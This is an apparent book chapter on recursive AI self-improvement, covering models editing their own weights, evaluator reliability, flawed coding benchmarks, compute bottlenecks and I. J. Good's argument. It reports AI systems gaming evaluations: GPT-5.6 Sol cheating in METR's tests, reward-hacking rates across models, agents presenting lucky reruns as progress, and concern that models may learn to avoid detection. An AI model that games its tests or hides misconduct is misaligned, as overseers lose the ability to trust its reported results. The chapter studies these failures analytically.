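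The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on the passage and its own statements. Zweiger and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for statements that led to better answers after training. Two rounds of this raised the result to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with statements by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

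For SEAL, the answer to the second question is therefore an unusually clear yes, because the reinforcement learning directly improves the model's skill at producing its own updates. But this skill is narrow, and people designed the procedure that trains it. SEAL does worse on inheritance, since the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier updates when Zweiger and colleagues applied many in a row.

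A-Evolve-Training works on the training recipe (the procedure and settings for training) and ran for four rounds on a model with 30 billion weights. A recipe is easy to pass on because it is a written procedure. Whether such a system gets better at writing recipes depends on which model proposes the changes. If an outside model always proposes them, as Claude did in Athanor, the trained model could improve for many rounds while the outside model stayed the same.

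### Editing weights directly

Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. In November 2026, two groups had a language model choose the weight changes by reasoning instead.

Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of a small model that often repeated itself endlessly. Astra traced the repetition to one pattern in the model's internal activity and weakened it. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that rarely repeats itself. Astra's own weights didn't change in this work.

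In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, is an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In each session, it received its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python workspace in which the usual training calculations were blocked. It could run itself up to 20 times to test its edits. In the main series of sessions, the software also tested the edit on problems set aside for that purpose, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

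The model's main fault was that it often failed to finish. In one case, it repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of a certain type. According to the model's own explanation, this makes the layers lose older material faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

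Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the accuracy of the finished answers is the share of all answers that are correct divided by the share that are finished.

| Version | Correct | Unfinished | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The edits made the model finish its answers more often, but the finished answers were no more accurate than before. So both groups got their gains mainly by reducing the same kind of fault, and neither has shown that a model can write new knowledge or better reasoning into its weights this way.

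In another task, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with random numbers, which reduced the copy's score to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty part by looking for unusually large weights, and limited their size. This raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The undamaged model had also changed 19 healthy parts, and the copy would have reached 55.0% without those changes.

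Fan and colleagues say this ability emerges with scale, because the three smaller models they tried either made no edit or broke themselves. The model with 9 billion weights fell from 47.5% to zero. However, they analysed only one session per smaller model on its own weights, and the largest model also withdrew its edit under the same length limit as the others. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit, which made each test faster and left time for more.

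### Whether the gains accumulate

The model did not keep improving from one session to the next, because every session started from the original weights, as Fan and colleagues state in the appendix. The model submitted no edit in five of the eight sessions. The other three produced separate edits, which scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The Rio Times correctly reports that the gains don't build on one another, while Huxiu wrongly reports eight consecutive rounds of improvement.

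The misunderstanding probably comes from the abstract, which says that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. Fan and colleagues treat each submitted edit as a replacement for the previous one, and the three edits happened to come in order of increasing accuracy. The sessions differed only in their random seed, so every order was equally likely, and the chance of this one was one in six. In the reverse order, the first edit would have improved the model in use, and each of the other two would have made it worse.

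The next session therefore starts without these edits, although they are permanent and somebody could build on them. The second question is also open, because the original model did the editing in every session. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session. It might do better because it is more likely to finish its reasoning, but it would also have less of the only fault that a model has fixed in itself in these sessions.

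## Who judges whether a design is better

A system that rewrites itself needs a way to tell whether the new version is better. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating tests for agents, points out that current self-improvement loops judge new versions with a program that existed before the loop started, such as a benchmark's tests. The loop has no other information about success, so it gets better at whatever the program rewards, even if that is the wrong thing.

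Even random errors in an evaluator use up part of the gain. Suppose a system tries 100 variations on a design and keeps the one with the highest score. The true quality of the variations has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of *e*. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + *e*²), and the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. On average, only a fraction 1/(1 + *e*²) of this lead is real, which leaves a true gain of

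2.5/√(1 + *e*²).

| Evaluator's typical error (*e*) | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

A worse evaluator therefore makes the apparent gain larger and the true gain smaller. The formula assumes bell curves and errors unrelated to quality. If bad designs can score well by exploiting the evaluator, the true gain may be negative.

### From proof to self-assessment

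Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels of reliability. The top level is formal verifiers, such as programs that check a mathematical proof line by line. A system that learns to prove theorems can train on the proofs that pass without learning from an invalid one. But someone still has to state the right theorem. If a programmer asks for a sorting program but only requires proof that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

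The second level is execution feedback, or running the design to see what happens. Unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program's behaviour, are an example. They miss whatever nobody thought to test, which is how Bun's new version passed its whole test suite despite having 19 regressions.

Learned judges, the third level, are models that grade other models' work. They can grade work that unit tests can't, such as an essay or a research plan. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but the order and length of the answers influenced their judgments, and they favoured answers they had written themselves. If a developer trains a system hard enough against a learned judge, the system's work improves for a while and then gets worse, even as the judge's scores keep rising.

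A model's own signals, such as how confident it is or how often its answers agree, rank lowest. They are easy to obtain and work for almost any task. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount they changed fell by 55%, and most of the changes were rewording. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again. The typical failure is a self-confirming loop, in which a model rewards itself for a mistake it is sure of and becomes surer. Claude's rating of its own share of Anthropic's work carries some of the same risk.

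Chen and colleagues find that the most convincing cases of self-improvement use evaluators from the top two levels, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. The pattern may partly reflect what researchers choose to study, since experiments with tests that need few resources are faster to run and easier to publish.

No evaluator can be perfect, even in theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an ideal checker that compares an old agent *p* with a new agent *q*, always gives an answer, and accepts *q* exactly when *q* is better. If such a checker existed, a programmer could put a copy of it inside *q*. The new agent could then run the checker on itself and work worse than *p* if accepted and better than *p* if rejected, so the checker would be wrong either way.

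Any real checker for such agents must therefore miss some improvements or accept some changes that aren't improvements. The theorem allows a cautious checker that never accepts a bad change but rejects some good ones. Because the theorem relies on a very artificial agent, it doesn't show how often checkers fail in practice.

### Reward hacking

An evaluator's flaws matter more when the system being scored exploits them, which is called reward hacking. A version that was merely lucky usually loses its lead when someone tests it again, so retesting would have exposed the agents in InnovationEval that presented lucky reruns as progress. A hack scores well every time, so someone has to look at how the system got its score to catch it.

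In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted those runs.

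| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. The 270-hour figure is at least 24 times the lowest estimate. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the choice of counting method makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

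None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may underrate the model. Counting the runs as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit is about five and a half working years.

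METR considers none of the figures robust. From other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI supplied, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

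Some newer models seem to hack much less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But METR wrote in June that if future models showed far less bad behaviour, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

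Even a rate of 0.8% matters in a long search. Over 700 attempts, as many as autoresearch made, that rate would produce about six hacks, with a 99.6% chance of at least one. Autoresearch found only about 20 real improvements, and one hack could outscore them all. The actual number of hacks would depend on how many flaws the evaluator had.

A system can sometimes detect that its score has become misleading. Chen and colleagues report that A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran four rounds of changes to a training recipe, reached record scores on its internal measure while its results on an outside measure stayed flat. It then began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change, though without the outside measure it would have had nothing to compare that score with.

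### Faults in tests that people wrote

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of whether a model could fix real software. Each problem comes from an open-source project and consists of a bug report and the tests that programmers wrote for their own fix. The model sees the report but not the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that looked sound.

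OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 of these that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found that at least 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One test, for example, looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

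The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If models could pass none of those legitimately, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models might seem to have solved nearly every problem they fairly could.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For some problems, every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Part of the score therefore came from answers seen in training.

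Some tests were instead too lenient. According to *Veritas*, 26 of the 500 problems still had tests that accepted wrong repairs a year after the engineers' review. Lenient tests harm a self-improving system more than overly strict ones do, because the system keeps bad changes and builds on them rather than just discarding good ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If every broken task rejected correct answers, a model could legitimately score only about 70%. But some of the broken tasks accept incomplete fixes, and models may have guessed or remembered what the tests in others required.

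This benchmark has so many faulty tasks that we can't tell from the close scores of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE which one produces the agent that writes the best repairs.

### What checking costs

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured what share of the tokens used for self-improvement goes to checking. They gave agents 194 programming tasks in a fixed order and ran the series with two different models. An agent could learn from tasks it had finished, but only its first attempt at each task counted. The "tax" is the number of tokens used to improve the agent rather than to do the tasks.

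Three of the methods (Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI) propose changes to an agent's scaffold or written skills and test them by rerunning the agent on earlier tasks. In a much simpler method, the model reads excerpts from its failures after every four tasks and rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens. The agent then uses the new note without testing it first.

| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (millions) | Share of the tax spent on checking |
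|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 932 | no tax |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2,727 | 93.6% |
| Notes | 59.2% | 951 | none |

The three elaborate methods used roughly half to three fifths of their tokens for checking, counting the tokens used on the tasks in the total. In one series, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest agents it had already built and 182 million to do the tasks.

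The difference in cost is clear, but the difference in accuracy is less certain because each average comes from 388 attempts, and chance alone could shift it by two or three points. Zhang and colleagues also used only one order of tasks, and they acknowledge that an expensive improvement may be worth its cost if the agent uses it many times. A company that runs the same agent on millions of tasks could afford far more checking than these experiments allowed.

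The checks were expensive, and they were also weak because Meta-Harness and EvoSkill tested changes on only two to four recent tasks. Suppose the old agent succeeds at 60% of tasks and the new one at 70%. On four tasks, the new agent scores higher only 47% of the time. The two tie 28% of the time, and the old agent scores higher the other 25%.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for AIDE², an 80% chance of detecting this difference takes about 360 tasks for each agent, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same ones. Detecting a five-point improvement takes about 1,500. Improvements usually get smaller once a system has made the easy ones, so checking them takes more tasks.

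Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because the amount of merged code has increased eightfold. If reviewing a colleague's code took an hour a day in 2024, reviewing it as carefully would now take eight. The company can review less carefully, merge less code, or have AI do some of the reviewing.

### AI that reviews AI

Anthropic has chosen the last option, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Based on past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, the company estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. This is useful because those bugs had got past skilled engineers and whatever tests existed at the time.

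Anthropic doesn't say how many bugs it examined or how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. If the reviewer flagged half of all harmless changes too, engineers would soon ignore it. The reviewer would also have missed two thirds of the bugs. At that rate, if eight times as much code contained eight times as many bugs of this kind, more than five times as many would still reach users.

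Repeated reviews would help if each one missed different bugs. Three independent reviewers that each catch a third of the bugs would together catch about 70%. But three copies of Claude have the same weights and probably many of the same blind spots, so the second and third would add less. A model from another company might add more, although models trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes.

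In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter identified 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and software engineers then reviewed separately. The agents, working with a researcher who made the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. For the tasks flagged by the agents' group, the engineers' view of what was wrong overlapped with that group's view in 74% of cases.

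The biggest disagreement was about lenient tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI reviewers did so in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the AI reviewers were weakest at finding the fault that does the most harm in a self-improvement loop. Neither group examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many faults both would have missed.

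AI can also write the tests, but then something has to check them. *Veritas* notes that an agent writing a test, unlike one writing a program, has nothing to run to see whether its work is correct. People can help by supplying examples with known answers. The newspaper editor could run a new picture test on twenty good photographs and twenty grey squares, and reject the test if it passes any of the squares.

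### Judging the direction of research

In a diagram of their four levels, Chen and colleagues mark human research judgment as the level that self-improvement cannot yet reach. Their text treats it differently, because all four levels rank ways to judge progress towards a target, which someone must first choose. They divide setting a direction into proposing directions and judging the proposals.

One benchmark tests how well models judge research proposals, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR and human reviewers' scores for how sound they were. All twelve frontier models tested tended to be too optimistic. A laboratory that let such a model choose its projects would use chip time on many unsound ones.

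The ranking does not include coming up with directions or noticing when an old one is no longer worth following. A system can have an accurate evaluator, avoid reward hacking and keep improving, yet still be working on a question that has stopped mattering. Chen and colleagues call this failure "frame lock-in". For example, a laboratory might keep training a model to prove harder theorems, with a proof checker correctly showing progress every week, after its users have started asking for help choosing which theorems to prove.

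## Experiments, chips and power: what thinking cannot replace

An AI system could be excellent at judging research directions and still need experiments to find out which of its ideas work. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold before anyone builds it, but no theory reliably predicts how a new network layout or a different mix of data will affect a language model. Testing a change at full size would mean training two frontier models, one with the change and one without, so laboratories try ideas on small models first and repeat only the promising ones on larger models.

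### Results that change with size

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights during training. Most developers use AdamW, and researchers regularly propose alternatives that they say are faster, based on tests on small models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimisers and finds that most of the claimed advantages came from unfair tuning. The remaining advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 1.2 billion weights the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

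Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Three newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, as long as the researchers adjusted the learning rate and one other setting correctly for each size. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. An agent that copied its settings from a small model to a large one could therefore reject a good idea.

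Findings from a small model are more likely to hold in a larger one when the difference in size is modest. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), optimisers ranked almost the same at 210 million weights as at 124 million. Karpathy's autoresearch improvements also held up in a model with twice as many layers. The jump from a small test model to a frontier model is much larger.

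### How much past progress depended on scale

An idea can also look modest on a small model but be very valuable on a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

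The researchers took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the compute. Combined, the changes they tested made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total gain for small models stayed below 100 times.

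Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the gap widened with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A simple formula shows why a gap like this keeps growing. Suppose the LSTM's error falls with compute *C* as *C*^−*α*, and the Transformer's falls faster, as *C*^−*β*. Leaving out constant factors, the Transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute *C* by using only *C*^(*α*/*β*), so it saves a factor of

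*C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

If *α* were 0.07 and *β* were 0.10, the saving would grow as *C*^0.3 and double with every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, the switch to Transformers was worth a factor of 352. A change in how extra compute is divided between a larger network and more training text was worth a factor of 3.7. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that most of it go into the network, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network and the text should grow equally. Kaplan's team erred partly because their test models were small.

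Together, the changes produced a gain of about 3,360 times. The Transformer and the new division of compute account for 88% of this, if every tenfold gain counts equally. Most of the progress was therefore available only to developers with a lot of compute. A laboratory whose agents tested everything on small models might also discard an advance as important as the Transformer.

The 88% is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million weights to 2023 budgets many thousands of times larger than theirs. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in the exponents across hundreds of published models and found them negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and stopped at 2023, before reinforcement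 learning became a large part of training.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large models and describe an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the compute for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds a larger cluster of chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because compute was growing and those were the ones worth looking for. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms and find them. The history can't settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

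### Amdahl's law

Suppose a ten-day research project needs nine days of reading, coding and analysis and one day of training. If agents do the nine days of work ten times as fast, the whole project takes 1.9 days, a speedup of only 5.3 times.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit that the slower part sets. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same,

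speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.9, the speed-up can never exceed 10, however fast the agents become.

| Share of the work that speeds up (*p*) | That part is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The automated part may also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast, whether a person or an AI rewrites it.

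The law applies to one project at a time, but a researcher with agents can run several at once, preparing the next experiment while one model trains. If the laboratory's chips are already busy, though, more projects only make the queue longer. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" for progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic says that if AI did all the research, the pace would depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it better.

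Experiments already use most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released model.

Unlike human researchers, AI agents also need chips to think, and that chip time could have gone to experiments. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

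### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

Amdahl's law treats the need for experiments as fixed. A laboratory with many more researchers could try to get by with fewer or smaller experiments, and economists have a standard formula for this kind of exchange:

*Y* = (*aL*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*K*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *L* is research labour (human or AI), *K* is compute, and *a* is the weight given to labour. *r* measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. If *r* is 1, enough labour could make up for having no compute at all. As *r* approaches 0, more labour always helps, but each doubling of labour multiplies the pace by less than two. If *r* is negative, adding labour without adding compute can raise the pace only up to a ceiling.

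Take *a* = 0.5, *r* = −1 and *K* = 1. The formula becomes

*Y* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/*L*).

With *L* = 1, the pace is 1. As *L* grows without limit, 0.5/*L* approaches 0 and the pace approaches 2, so an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would only double the pace. This is Amdahl's law again, with *a* in place of *p* and *L* in place of *s*.

Small differences in *r* change the ceiling enormously:

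| *r* | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, reports that estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. One study of American factories implies a value of about −0.4. But a factory that hires more people without buying machines may be a poor guide to an AI laboratory.

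In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations from the AI laboratories OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have bought much more compute per employee.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *r*), which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If *σ* is above 1, compute and employees can replace each other well enough that there is no ceiling on progress, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds progress back.

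The first model gave an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a hard limit. The second model counted how many near-frontier-scale experiments a company could run. The price of these experiments had risen faster than wages because frontier models had grown so much. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

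Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. The second model therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make its estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

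Forethought's main reply to the compute argument is that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. They would choose more informative tests, run them on smaller models and stop as soon as the answer was clear. Autoresearch, for example, needed about 35 tests for each improvement. An agent that could rule out four fifths of the failures in advance would need about eight, so the same chips would yield more than four times as many improvements. This saving is limited, because even an agent with perfect foresight would have to run the one successful test for each improvement.

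Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half the compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. This doesn't help if experiments must be nearly as large as frontier training runs, because those runs keep growing. Forethought answers that if experiments had to be that large, progress would have slowed over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

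Figures from Cunningham and colleagues fit this account. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized training runs that the world's chips could support falls by about a quarter each year.

But the decade is weaker evidence than Forethought suggests. Each frontier run was much larger than the last, and according to Gundlach and colleagues, larger runs made the existing algorithms more valuable. With a fixed supply of chips, that source of progress would end. Forethought's best guess is that *r* lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put any ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. Forethought calls its note rough, and the guess rests mostly on reasoning about what abundant AI researchers could do.

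A laboratory could measure this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomised compute budgets. No laboratory has published such a test. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

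### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's safety restrictions in August 2026 give one small example of how a laboratory uses spare chips. On 7 August, the company confined Astra to more secure computing environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

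These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips. Out of every 100 chips, Astra lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other work ready for the chips, and they could switch models within days. OpenAI says this matches what its researchers reported.

The figures don't show how valuable the replacement work was. Once a company has paid for chips, even a mediocre experiment is better than leaving them idle. The figures also cover only one week and one kind of training. Still, they suggest that barring one model from a laboratory's chips will redirect the laboratory's research much more than reduce it.

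Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports Helen Toner's point that companies must divide limited data-centre capacity between paying users, training new models and open-ended research. More demand from users leaves less capacity for research in the short term, but it also brings in money for more chips.

### Chips, power and permission

An AI-designed chip is only a file until a factory makes it. Factories for the most advanced chips take years to build, and few companies can run them. The chips also need a building, cooling equipment, fast connections to one another and a steady supply of electricity. A large data centre may need new power lines, which cross other people's land.

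Despite all this, the supply has grown 3.3-fold each year, doubling about every seven months. If *r* is negative, the ceiling on progress rises in proportion to compute, so a laboratory that was always short of chips could still move fast as long as this growth continued. Anthropic thinks chip production, power grid expansion or the capacity of the connections could become the main limit on AI progress, though it doesn't consider a stall likely.

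Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Their budgets therefore depend on what investors expect AI to earn. An agent can write a persuasive business plan, but a laboratory still needs investors who believe the plan and will provide several billion dollars.

Local consent is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled for this reason in three years. Agents could help a developer find a better site or design a quieter cooling system, which might win over some neighbours, but residents and their elected officials would still make the decision.

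### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks these dependencies rule out AI that builds ever better AI. Live Science asked him about experiments such as A-Evolve-Training for its article *Could AI ever build itself?* He pointed out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. For real recursive self-improvement, he said, a system would also have to improve its own training, enhance its hardware and "test it exhaustively in real world settings".

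The usual reply is that better software needs no new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could plausibly speed up even if the hardware supply stopped growing on the day AI took over the research. Software gains on existing machines can be large. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

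This is a good answer to the claim that every improvement requires new hardware, but it is a weaker guide to how far software could improve alone, because researchers made those gains while their supply of chips was growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, freezing the supply of chips would initially halve the pace of progress, and software would have to improve twice as fast to make up for the loss.

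The reply also leaves out Bentley's requirement for testing in the real world. A laboratory can run a model's code within minutes, but some abilities take much longer to check. Checking whether a new model is better at designing medicines, for example, requires chemists to make the drugs and patients to take them. Anthropic accepts this limit too, saying that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

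## Does recursive self-improvement follow?

Recursive self-improvement only requires AI systems to get better at AI research, and a laboratory can run most of the tests for that itself. To make its model a better chemist, by contrast, it would have to wait for drug trials.

### I. J. Good's argument

Good published his argument in 1965, in a passage of a few lines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, quotes it. In steps, it runs as follows:

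1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could do the same again.
5. There would therefore "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion depends on the fourth step, which he doesn't state. The first three are fairly safe. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it, provided that a better design exists and the machine has the chips to build it.

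The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, yet the improvements together come to about 21%. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if one part of the loop holds up the rest. The time between rounds matters too. Steady gains of 10% would not amount to an explosion if each took twice as long as the last.

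Good also required a broader range of abilities than the self-improvement loop needs. A system could be very bad at writing poetry or running a hospital and still be an excellent AI researcher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow abilities could improve rapidly while the broad ones improved at an ordinary pace.

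### Whether human goals break the loop

One objection to Good's argument is that people set the goals, so the loop is never the machine's own. But a laboratory head could order a better model once, specifying a budget and a set of tests, and the system could work on that order for ten rounds. Choosing research problems and judging results, however, come up in every round, probably hundreds of times.

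If people keep those jobs, the time they take limits how fast the loop can run, however fast the agents are (Amdahl's law). The objection therefore applies while people do the recurring work and are slow at it, and in 2026 they still do most of it. The fact that people gave the original order does not prevent recursive self-improvement.

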